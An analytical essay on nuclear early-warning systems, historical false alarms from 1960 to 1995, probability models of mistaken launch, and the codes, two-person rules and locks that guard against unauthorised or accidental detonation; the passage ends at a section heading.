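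Podvig thinks an accident can be severe enough to change the context by itself, so that people might believe an unexpected warning even in peacetime. He therefore considers some defenders of the current arrangements only partly right when they say that nobody would believe such a warning. On 11 September 2001, when relations between the United States and Russia were good, an American fighter pilot saw the Pentagon burning and assumed that a Russian cruise missile had hit it. Russia had an exercise that day in which its bombers were to fly towards the United States and Canada, and it cancelled the flights after learning of the attacks.

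### The American and Russian systems in 2026

The United States still has the stronger warning system, but it was built mainly to detect missiles coming from the north. In 1967 the Soviet Union deployed a weapon that would travel south over Antarctica to avoid American radars. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, says Russia has revived this approach with its Sarmat ICBM, which it tested in May 2026. Satellites could still detect the launch, but if no radar could detect the missile, officers would have one kind of evidence instead of two.

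Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Soviet planners developed anti-satellite weapons to threaten the relatively few American warning satellites, and that Russia still regards attacks on American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. The unexplained loss of a warning satellite during a crisis would therefore look like evidence of an attack, and would also remove one means of checking for it.

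Russia has less time because of geography. Podvig's calculations from 2006 compare the two countries:

| | Russian attack on the United States | American attack on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of submarine missiles | About 25 minutes | About 15 minutes or less |
| Satellites and radars have both detected the attack | Usually 20 to 25 minutes before impact | 15 to 17 minutes before impact, in some cases 10 |

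American submarines can fire from close to Russia, but Podvig assumed that Russian submarines would not patrol near the American coast. Russian radars are also closer than American ones to the targets they protect, so they detect incoming missiles later. At that time, Russia's satellites could not detect missiles launched from the Pacific.

Newer satellites should have closed that gap. The older Soviet type looked for missiles against the dark background of space, so it could see only launches from American territory. Russia has launched six Tundra satellites since November 2015, and these can apparently look straight down and pick out a missile against the Earth. The *Early warning* page of Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, says that four are thought to be enough for continuous coverage of all likely launch areas, but that reliable detection would probably take ten.

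How many of the six satellites still work is disputed. On 28 December 2025, Podvig reported in his newsletter, *Russian Nuclear Forces*, that only one appeared to be operational. He had noticed that the satellites were no longer making the regular orbital corrections that had been a good sign of health in the older type. Four days later, on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), he conceded that he might have spoken too soon. Other satellite-watchers had pointed out that four of the six were staying near their assigned positions, that all four had begun drifting west at the same time, as they would in a planned manoeuvre, and that they were still transmitting. Podvig found this fairly convincing but thought the constellation didn't look healthy. He expected the situation to become clearer within a few months, but his next update, in August 2026, covered only radars.

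The radar network is in better shape. The website lists working radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus, though there are doubts about some of these too. Ukrainian drones struck the Armavir site in southern Russia on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both radars there. *Early warning* lists them as operational, but the August update on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) says it is not known whether they have resumed work. Podvig is also unsure about the radars at Olenegorsk in the far north, where the latest Google Earth image dates from 2021. If the satellites are failing, Russia depends on these radars alone, and its first warning would come at about the time when radar should be confirming a satellite warning.

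Russia also relies more on automation at this stage, according to Ryabikhin. Software raises the threat level without waiting for a person. The operator reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is a mistake and should go no further. Designers originally planned to let operators of the older satellites assess launches visually, but later removed the visual channel. They reasoned that highly qualified professionals write the algorithm and test it repeatedly, whereas an operator has less training and may be upset. But Ryabikhin, a former Soviet air force officer, thinks that nobody can foresee every natural event or human error and write it into an algorithm, and that the process is impossible without people.

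### Can better warning make a mistaken launch more likely?

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) warned that the breakdown of Russia's early-warning radars and satellites was raising the risk of accidental nuclear war, and held that repairing them would make everyone safer. Podvig later changed his view. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), he argued that the decline had probably not raised the risk, and in 2006 he argued that repairs could make things worse.

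Podvig reasons that a mistaken launch requires both a false alarm and people who believe it. Better equipment produces fewer false alarms but makes people more likely to believe them. Suppose an upgrade cuts serious false alarms from one every 10 years to one every 50, while the chance that leaders act on one rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch doubles, from 1 in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001) to 2 in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.01), even though there are a fifth as many serious false alarms. Podvig suspects that the highly trusted American system may already be more likely than the Russian one to cause a mistaken launch, despite giving fewer false alarms.

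Podvig thought Russia's leaders had little reason to trust their warning system. Soviet planners expected hours or days of tension before any war, enough time to disperse their mobile missiles and submarines, so in peacetime they did not count on launching on warning. The system then decayed slowly enough for the military to learn to discount it. A sudden repair would restore the military's confidence before it had learned from experience how well the new equipment worked.

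Podvig objects to extra sensors and shared data for different reasons. In the late 1990s some analysts wanted to put sensors beside missile silos so that each country could see that the other had not launched. Podvig replies that the absence of a signal from such a sensor might raise suspicions of tampering. In 1998 the two governments agreed to set up a centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened. He says that if one side detected an attack that the other's data did not show, the exchange could cause the misunderstanding it was meant to prevent. He also worries that leaders who think warning systems make a crisis manageable will be more willing to start one. He would prefer to take warning systems out of the decision to launch altogether.

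Part of this argument holds even if nobody trusts the equipment more than it deserves. A leader who will launch only if at least 90% sure that an attack is real will never launch by mistake with one sensor, because a warning from one sensor gives only a 50% chance in the crisis column of the table. With two sensors, the same leader will launch if both give a false alarm, though this would be extremely rare.

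The same table also supports what seems the best reply to Podvig, that a second sensor can show that nothing is there. In a crisis, the chance of attack after one alarm is 50% if no second sensor is available, but 1% if the second sensor is working and sees nothing. Barrett imagines a scenario in which Russia lacks that check. Money is short, a northern radar is failing its tests, and the one satellite in position to see the northern United States detects flares near the missile fields. Then space debris hits the satellite and it stops transmitting. The operators can't tell whether it saw missiles or a gas fire, or whether it was sabotaged. Distrust of the equipment might be enough to keep them calm in an ordinary week, but it's much less reassuring in a crisis, when leaders may be more afraid of missing a real attack.

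Podvig answers that missing information does no harm if the command system was never designed to use it. That may have been true of Russia in 2006, but it is a less safe assumption now, given Putin's 2018 remarks about launching after a warning. Russia has also carried out most of the upgrade. In 2003 Podvig thought it safe to assume that Russia would never have a radar network able to give early warning of an attack, but by December 2016, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*, he had reported that three new radars would leave no gaps in the network's coverage.

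There is little evidence from experience for either side. Russia had no working warning satellites for almost four months in 2001, after a fire at a control centre, and lost them all again in early 2015. Neither gap led to a launch, which fits Podvig's view, but a mistaken launch is so unlikely in any given year that its absence over a few months means very little. His conclusion also depends on how much trust rises when equipment improves, which he does not measure.

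Ryabikhin wants the data exchange centre revived and extended to more countries, because a second country's data could expose an error in the first's. He adds that a massive retaliatory strike would not be justified even if a warning system registers a missile and a warhead lands, because the launch could have been a mistake, an act of terrorism or an exercise gone wrong.

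## False alarms and what stopped them

Historians can follow five false alarms from the first bad signal to the all-clear. The evidence is best for the three American cases, because officials wrote secret memos about two of them within weeks and an Air Force historian covered the third. Public knowledge of the Soviet alarm of 1983 comes mostly from the officer on duty, and much of what is known about the Russian alarm of 1995 comes from statements to the press.

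### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The first American radar site for detecting ICBMs, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operations on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose into its beams, and the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent more pulses, which is presumably why the moon looked like something much closer.

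According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, officers at NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impacts. The object was also very slow, reaching the upper of the radar's two beams 20 minutes after it entered the lower one. Ray does not say how long the officers took to dismiss the alarm.

Thule had no tracking radar at the time because the Air Force had left it out of the first phase to save money. One of that radar's jobs was to reduce false alarms. Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Then vehicles near the antennas caused false alarms, followed by satellites and their debris, until another modification in July 1961.

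Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and *Time* described a television re-creation in which more than a hundred unknown objects appeared on the screens. In a popular version, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Even if all of this is true, the officers may have dismissed the alarm quickly.

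NORAD had reason to be sceptical of new equipment. In a 1958 test of the Arctic radar line that watched for bombers, one type of radar set off about 9,750 alarms, of which 14 percent were genuine (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, 1975). If NORAD had believed the alarm caused by the moon, many bombers would probably have taken off first, and commanders could still have recalled them.

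### Test data on the live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the computers passed it automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded President Carter a secret report on the incident from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

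The Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference, and Brown says the participants rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to assess with confidence that there was no attack. According to one National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This contradicts both other accounts and is probably a mistake.

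Accounts also disagree about how far American forces reacted. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the people involved, though he also wanted to reassure Carter. He may have left out preliminary warnings to crews because they did not formally change the alert level.

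NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. In response, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

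The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it in June 1980. The 2,200 figure fits June better, because a fault that month was filling screens with twos and zeros.

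### The faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes they had sent bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, the SAC screen showed 2,020 ICBMs after six minutes, and the Pentagon's screen began showing 200 missiles after twelve. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

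*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, traced the fault to a device that prepared NORAD's messages for sending. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts so they could tell the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the altered numbers being sent.

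Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays showed different attacks at different command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer still convened a Threat Assessment Conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically started preparations to launch the Pacific commander's flying command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

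NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June. The trap failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

NORAD then changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. Strategic Air Command stopped moving its crews on a single indication alone. According to a military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the command would now wait for NORAD to express medium or high confidence, or for data directly from the sensors.

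### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A siren sounded, and the system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors by phone that it was a false alarm.

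He had no proof that the alarm was false. In a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, he said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. After perhaps fifteen minutes, ground radars had still detected no missiles, which confirmed his judgment. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at a time of year when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields were unfavorably aligned.

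It is hard to establish how much depended on Petrov, who often gets credit for preventing a nuclear war. If the Soviet system already worked as Ryabikhin describes, Petrov could not have stopped the warning from reaching his superiors, but he could have given them a reason to disbelieve it. They could also have consulted the radars, and according to Podvig, Soviet planners did not count on launching on warning in peacetime.

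But tensions were already high. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, and some Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. If Petrov, the duty officer, had vouched for the satellite warning, they would have had to decide how to respond with their own expert backing it and only minutes left for radar to show it was false. His judgement probably removed a serious danger, even if a launch was still several decisions away.

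### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. They saw a multistage rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, climbing from a region where American submarines might operate. A single missile could have been an attempt to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

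The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase (a portable terminal linking the president to the command system) was switched on. According to most accounts, Russian officers needed about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

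Some analysts consider this the closest call of the five because no other alarm is known to have reached a head of state while it was still unresolved. Sceptics reply that switching on the briefcase lets a president talk to his commanders and does not start a launch. They also suspect that Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, enjoyed telling the story. No public record shows that anyone advised him to fire. The alarm went higher up the chain of command than the American ones, but that alone is weak evidence of how likely he was to order a launch.

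### Which checks caught which errors

| Cause | Case | What exposed the error | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor detected something harmless | Thule, 1960; Soviet satellites, 1983 | No predicted impacts in 1960; too few missiles, then silent radars, in 1983 | A check for broken computer parts |
| Equipment corrupted the data | The chip, 1980 | Direct sensor data, and numbers that made no sense | NORAD's own display, which looked normal |
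| People let test data into a live system | NORAD, 1979 | Satellites and radars that had detected nothing | Looking for an implausible attack, since the simulation was realistic |
| Officers misread a real launch | Norway, 1995 | The rocket's path | A second type of sensor, since the rocket was real |

The 1979 case could also go in the second row, since nobody ever found out exactly how the test data crossed over.

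Each alarm ended when somebody looked for something that a real attack would have produced and did not find it. This is a good check, but it takes time, because the sensor that should detect the missiles must first have a chance to do so. An attack from a nearby submarine leaves very little time. When the radar in Oregon mistook a space object for a submarine missile in October 1979, Odom got a call at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

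### Sagan's case against the safeguards

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The machines produced false information, but people recognised it and prevented anything irrevocable. The senators thought starting the bombers' engines was prudent, since the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape and many more steps were required before they could attack. Brown had similarly told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. Defenders of the ICBM force still rely on the senators' conclusion. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* cites it to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war.

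The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that leave little time to intervene and whose parts interact in complicated ways. On this view, adding safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the others, and because people take more risks when they believe something else will catch their mistakes. Sagan also argued that military organisations learn badly from near misses because they have reasons to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual and call the rest of the system sound.

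The 1980 alarms fit Sagan's argument well. The filler messages were a safeguard, sent to show that the lines worked, but they allowed a broken chip to produce false reports of a missile attack. The software trap then failed, and the conference meant to resolve the alarm led another command aircraft to take off.

Test data had also been mixed up with live warning 17 years before the 1979 false alarm. Sagan found that on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon.

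His claim about luck is harder to assess. Sagan pointed out that a Soviet missile test might have happened during one of these alarms, so the sensors would also have detected something. Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough estimate. From January 1979 to June 1980 (547 days), officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about 0.27 a day. The chance of one starting during a 32-minute alarm was therefore about 0.27 × 32 / 1,440, or 0.6%. Including conferences about harmless detections raises the total to 3,850 and the chance to about 14%.

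A threatening detection was unlikely to coincide with the false alarm of 3 June, but it would not have been unusual for the sensors to be reporting something. In a crisis, both sides might test and move missiles more often, and threatening detections and false alarms would no longer be independent.

Sagan seems right about how the failures arose, and the senators seem right that the June 1980 false alarm was far from causing a launch. Officers ended the alarm using direct sensor data that bypassed the broken device. Redundancy worked when the second source was independent of the first. Neither interpretation establishes what the same officers would have done if they had been expecting an attack.

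Brown had found the 1979 alarm reassuring overall, but after June 1980 he told Carter that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. He still trusted the people, but he worried that repeated false alarms might lead them to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers sorting out bad data could still have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

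### Where the figure of 20,784 comes from

NORAD's yearly counts of *routine* missile display conferences between 1977 and 1984 add up to 20,784. Writers on nuclear risk often give this total as the number of false indications of missile attack that American warning systems produced in those years. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, helped to spread the figure in the 1980s.

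| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 |
| Total | 20,784 | 1,152 |

Hart and Goldwater give the same figures for 1979 and explain that officers held routine conferences about events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and also when someone had moved or adjusted a sensor. It is therefore wrong to call them all false indications of attack. The 1,152 conferences in the right-hand column are a better measure of how often officers had to rule out a threat, although some concerned real but harmless launches.

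Serious alarms were much rarer. Hart and Goldwater counted four Threat Assessment Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, triggered by the space object over Oregon, the test data, the Soviet launch from the Kuril Islands, and the faulty chip. The next level, a Missile Attack Conference with the president, had never happened. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, but its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

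### The model of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler tried to turn this history into a probability in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). Their fault tree is the forerunner of the one Barrett later used for RAND. It has branches for each country and for calm and crisis periods. In simplified form, each branch multiplies three quantities:

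yearly rate of mistaken launches = false alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches the leader unresolved × chance that the leader then orders a launch

The model treats false alarms and crises as random events that occur at a steady average rate. It bases the rate of alarms partly on the American conference counts and the rate of crises partly on past confrontations. There is no comparable public count for Russia, and no leader is known to have launched on a false alarm, so the other inputs depend heavily on judgement. The model uses ranges instead of single values for the uncertain inputs. Its central estimate of the risk is about 1% a year, with a 90% range from roughly 0.02% to 7%.

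The top of that range is about 350 times the bottom. A calculation with Hart and Goldwater's numbers shows why it is so hard to narrow. Four Threat Assessment Conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. If 1 in 20 such alarms reached the president unresolved, and a president would launch in 1 in 100 of those cases, the risk would be 2.7 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.13% a year. If 1 in 5 reached the president unresolved, and a president would launch in 1 in 10 of those cases, the risk would be about 5% a year. None of the four alarms reached a president unresolved, but that would happen 81% of the time if the rate were 1 in 20 and 41% of the time if it were 1 in 5, so it does little to narrow the range.

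Decades without a mistaken launch do not narrow the range much either. The chance of going 40 years without one would be about 5% if the annual risk were 7%, 67% if it were 1%, and 99% if it were 0.02%. The record is therefore evidence against the top of the range, but it cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.02% risk.

The assumption of steady rates is another weakness. NORAD redesigned its equipment after 1980, and the conference counts are now more than forty years old. A leader's decision also depends on who the leader is, what the advisers say and whether the two countries already seem to be heading for war, so it is not much like a random draw.

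The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a war. A measure that halves the chance of an unresolved alarm reaching a leader, and changes nothing else, halves the risk on every branch where it applies, whatever the true starting level. The condition that nothing else changes may not hold, however, since Podvig argues against better warning systems on the grounds that leaders would be more willing to believe the alarms that remained.

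## Locks, codes and two-person rules against unauthorised launch

Unauthorised launch is easier for engineers to prevent than mistaken launch, because a launch on a false warning follows the normal sequence of steps exactly. As Podvig points out, somebody who tries to fire a missile without permission will probably depart from that sequence, so designers can work out beforehand what the attempt would look like and block it.

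*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the legal authority to order a launch, which usually belongs to a leader, from the physical ability to launch, which belongs to people much further down. Most barriers to unauthorised launch divide that ability among several people so that nobody has all of it. Some barriers are codes. An authenticating code proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or warhead. Officers who wanted to start a war could ignore a missing authenticating code, but they could not fire without the enabling code.

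### From the president's card to the missile

The president proves his or her identity with a plastic card known as the "biscuit". Nothing on the card unlocks a weapon, though people often say that it holds "the nuclear codes". It reportedly carries a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates each day (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). When the president gives an order, the Pentagon's war room asks for that code.

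A correct code proves only that the caller has the president's card. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. President Clinton reportedly lost his for months. A thief would still have to convince the war room that he was the president, so a lost card probably threatens the ability to retaliate more than it raises the risk of a false order.

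The war room then turns the decision into an emergency action message containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Each crew opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares the code on it with the one in the message. Someone who broke into the radio network and sent a correctly formatted order would fail this check without the matching code.

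Two officers staff each Minuteman control centre. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, now a museum. The officers took two launch keys from a small red safe and had to turn them together in switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, written for the Air Force, explains that the crew now has to turn a key and three other switches at the same time.

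The two-person rule works only if both people are awake and watching each other. Blair (2015) says that missile crews of his era routinely slept on duty and that the Air Force ignored it. In July 2008 a crew at Minot in North Dakota fell asleep when they should have been watching a container of missile codes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force found the codes had stayed locked up throughout.

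When both officers in a crew turn their keys, they cast one vote to launch. The missiles launch only when they receive votes from two separate crews, or from one crew and an airborne command post, so a rogue crew can't launch them alone. Five crews share each squadron of 50 missiles, so two crews can still carry out a valid order if the other three refuse.

A hypothetical example shows why the threshold is two. Suppose each crew has a 20% chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling when a valid order arrives, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of trying to launch without a valid order. The example assumes that the crews act independently and leaves out the airborne vote.

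| Votes needed from five crews | A valid order fails | A rogue launch in any year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5 | 67% | Practically zero |

Requiring launch votes from two of the five crews instead of one makes a rogue launch 50,000 times less likely and reduces reliability only slightly. Requiring all five votes would make retaliation too unreliable. These estimates assume that the crews act independently, so they do not hold if, for example, two crews conspire.

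The unlock code guards against crews conspiring to launch without authorisation. Before voting, crews have to enable the missiles, a step Wiese's source compares to cocking a pistol, using a code that arrives in the launch order. Two crews who conspired would have four keys and enough votes, but not the code. The Air Force changes the codes every year. Technicians have to open up the launch sites to do this, a job that takes up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

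Wiese writes that the Air Force screens its nuclear personnel to weed out both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock on the nuclear weapon itself. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, it was first called a "Prohibited Action Link" and its original purpose was to guard against America's allies.

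Around 1960, American inspectors visited NATO bases where allied aircraft carried American bombs. They found jets on the runway carrying fully operational nuclear weapons, with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

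President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962. His order was titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO" (Interhack, *National Security Action Memorandum 160*).

The armed forces resisted the locks for years. They objected that a lock might keep a weapon from working in a war if the code did not arrive or the mechanism jammed. According to *When your security is too secure*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, senior generals also thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks because in a crisis they could scatter locked weapons across the countryside without losing control of any that an enemy captured.

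Installation of the locks was slow. When two NATO members clashed in 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many American tactical weapons in Europe still had none. In 1981, about half of the weapons there still relied on mechanical combination locks.

The earliest locks took a three-digit combination. Later mechanical locks took four digits, so that two people could each know half. Electronic locks followed, with codes of 6 and then 12 digits, and these disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If the limit were ten guesses (the real limit is not public), a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. Designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing the code, so they buried the lock deep inside the weapon and made tampering disable the weapon until a factory rebuilt it.

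### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

Blair is the source of the popular story that the secret code for launching America's Minuteman missiles was for years 00000000. After press reports in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military about it. The military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

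Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The one in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and gives their normal setting as 00000000. In the launch checklist, the crew flips a switch to enable the missiles but does not dial in a code. By March 1978 the checklist included a step for inserting an unlock code.

According to Strategic Air Command's internal history for 1977, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and it would let one officer sleep during a shift to make the heavier workload bearable. That weakened the two-person rule. To compensate, the command removed the enable code from the control centres and had it arrive with the launch order instead, which ended what the history calls the centres' "independent launch capability".

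This history is the best evidence in the dispute because the command wrote it for its own use, decades before anyone argued about the zeros. It supports Blair on the most important point, that before 1977 missile crews could unlock their missiles without a secret from outside. The denial may still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, flipping the switch released a "secure code" to the launch equipment, so the zeros may have been only the thumbwheels' resting position.

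The popular version is also exaggerated, because nobody could have started a war by dialling eight zeros alone. The keys, the second officer and the votes were all still necessary. The zeros also had nothing to do with the locks on bombs in Europe. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair's original note confuses permissive action links, which are part of the weapon, with separate "use control systems" such as the one on Minuteman.

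### Where the code is kept

What a crew could do alone depends mainly on whether it already has everything it needs to fire.

| Force | Where the enabling code is | What a crew could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | Outside the control centres since 1977 | It could not unlock the missiles, and would be one vote short |
| US submarines | Outside the submarine since 1997 | It could have fired before 1997 if enough of the crew cooperated, but not now |
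| British submarines | No outside code is publicly known | It could probably fire if enough of the crew cooperated |
| Russian forces | With the General Staff, by most accounts | It should not be able to fire |

The US Navy resisted coded locks much longer than the Air Force. It argued that nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea, no foreigners had custody of the weapons, and a code might never reach a submerged submarine. The Navy relied instead on requiring several people to cooperate in a launch. Knight-Boyle reports that firing the missiles takes four people, including the captain and the navigation officer. In 1997 the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to all its submarine missiles, so crews could no longer fire them without an outside code.

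Lewis and Tertrais name the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have enabling codes, but not Britain. A British submarine crew can check that an order is authentic using material on board, but as far as outsiders know, it needs no code from shore to fire. This is probably because submarines are Britain's only nuclear force, and an attack on London could destroy whoever held the code. A crew that needed the code could then not fire, even if the prime minister's letters of last resort, which are sealed instructions for that situation, ordered it to. To preserve its ability to retaliate, Britain accepts the risk that officers might conspire to launch without authorisation.

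Most specialists believe that Russia's General Staff, the high command of its armed forces, holds the unlock codes and can launch some missiles by remote command, without any action by their crews. This arrangement protects well against a rogue crew, but it makes control depend much more on a few people and computers in Moscow. There is much less public evidence about Russia's controls than about those of the United States.

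### Stopping a warhead from going off in an accident

A code lock can't be relied on to stop a bomb from detonating in a burning aircraft, so designers put the parts that fire the warhead behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get in only through switches called strong links. One closes only after an operator's input produces a pattern of signals that is very unlikely to arise by chance. Another closes only when sensors detect the motion of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a rocket followed by free fall.

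Tests and analysis suggest that a single strong link would fail to protect the warhead in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. If two strong links fail independently of each other, the chance that both fail is less than 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is the Department of Defense's limit for a nuclear detonation in an accident. But a fierce enough fire could damage both at once, and then the two probabilities can't be multiplied this way. Designers therefore add a weak link, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature and disables the firing circuit before the strong links fail.

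The conventional explosive around the nuclear core can also go off in a crash, but it can produce a full nuclear explosion only if it detonates in a precisely timed pattern. Designers aim for less than a one-in-a-million chance that a detonation starting at a single point would produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

Older weapons had less protection. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and in one bomb the crash defeated all but one of the safety mechanisms. After later accidents in Spain and Greenland, the Air Force stopped flying training missions with real nuclear weapons, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*.

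Missiles could also malfunction. Blair found a 1962 Minuteman manual that describes an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met and one more error or fault could start a countdown. The crew could hold this off for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, he writes, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. He also obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They range from broken handling equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of how close any weapon came to detonating.

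### Fifty lost missiles and one stray one

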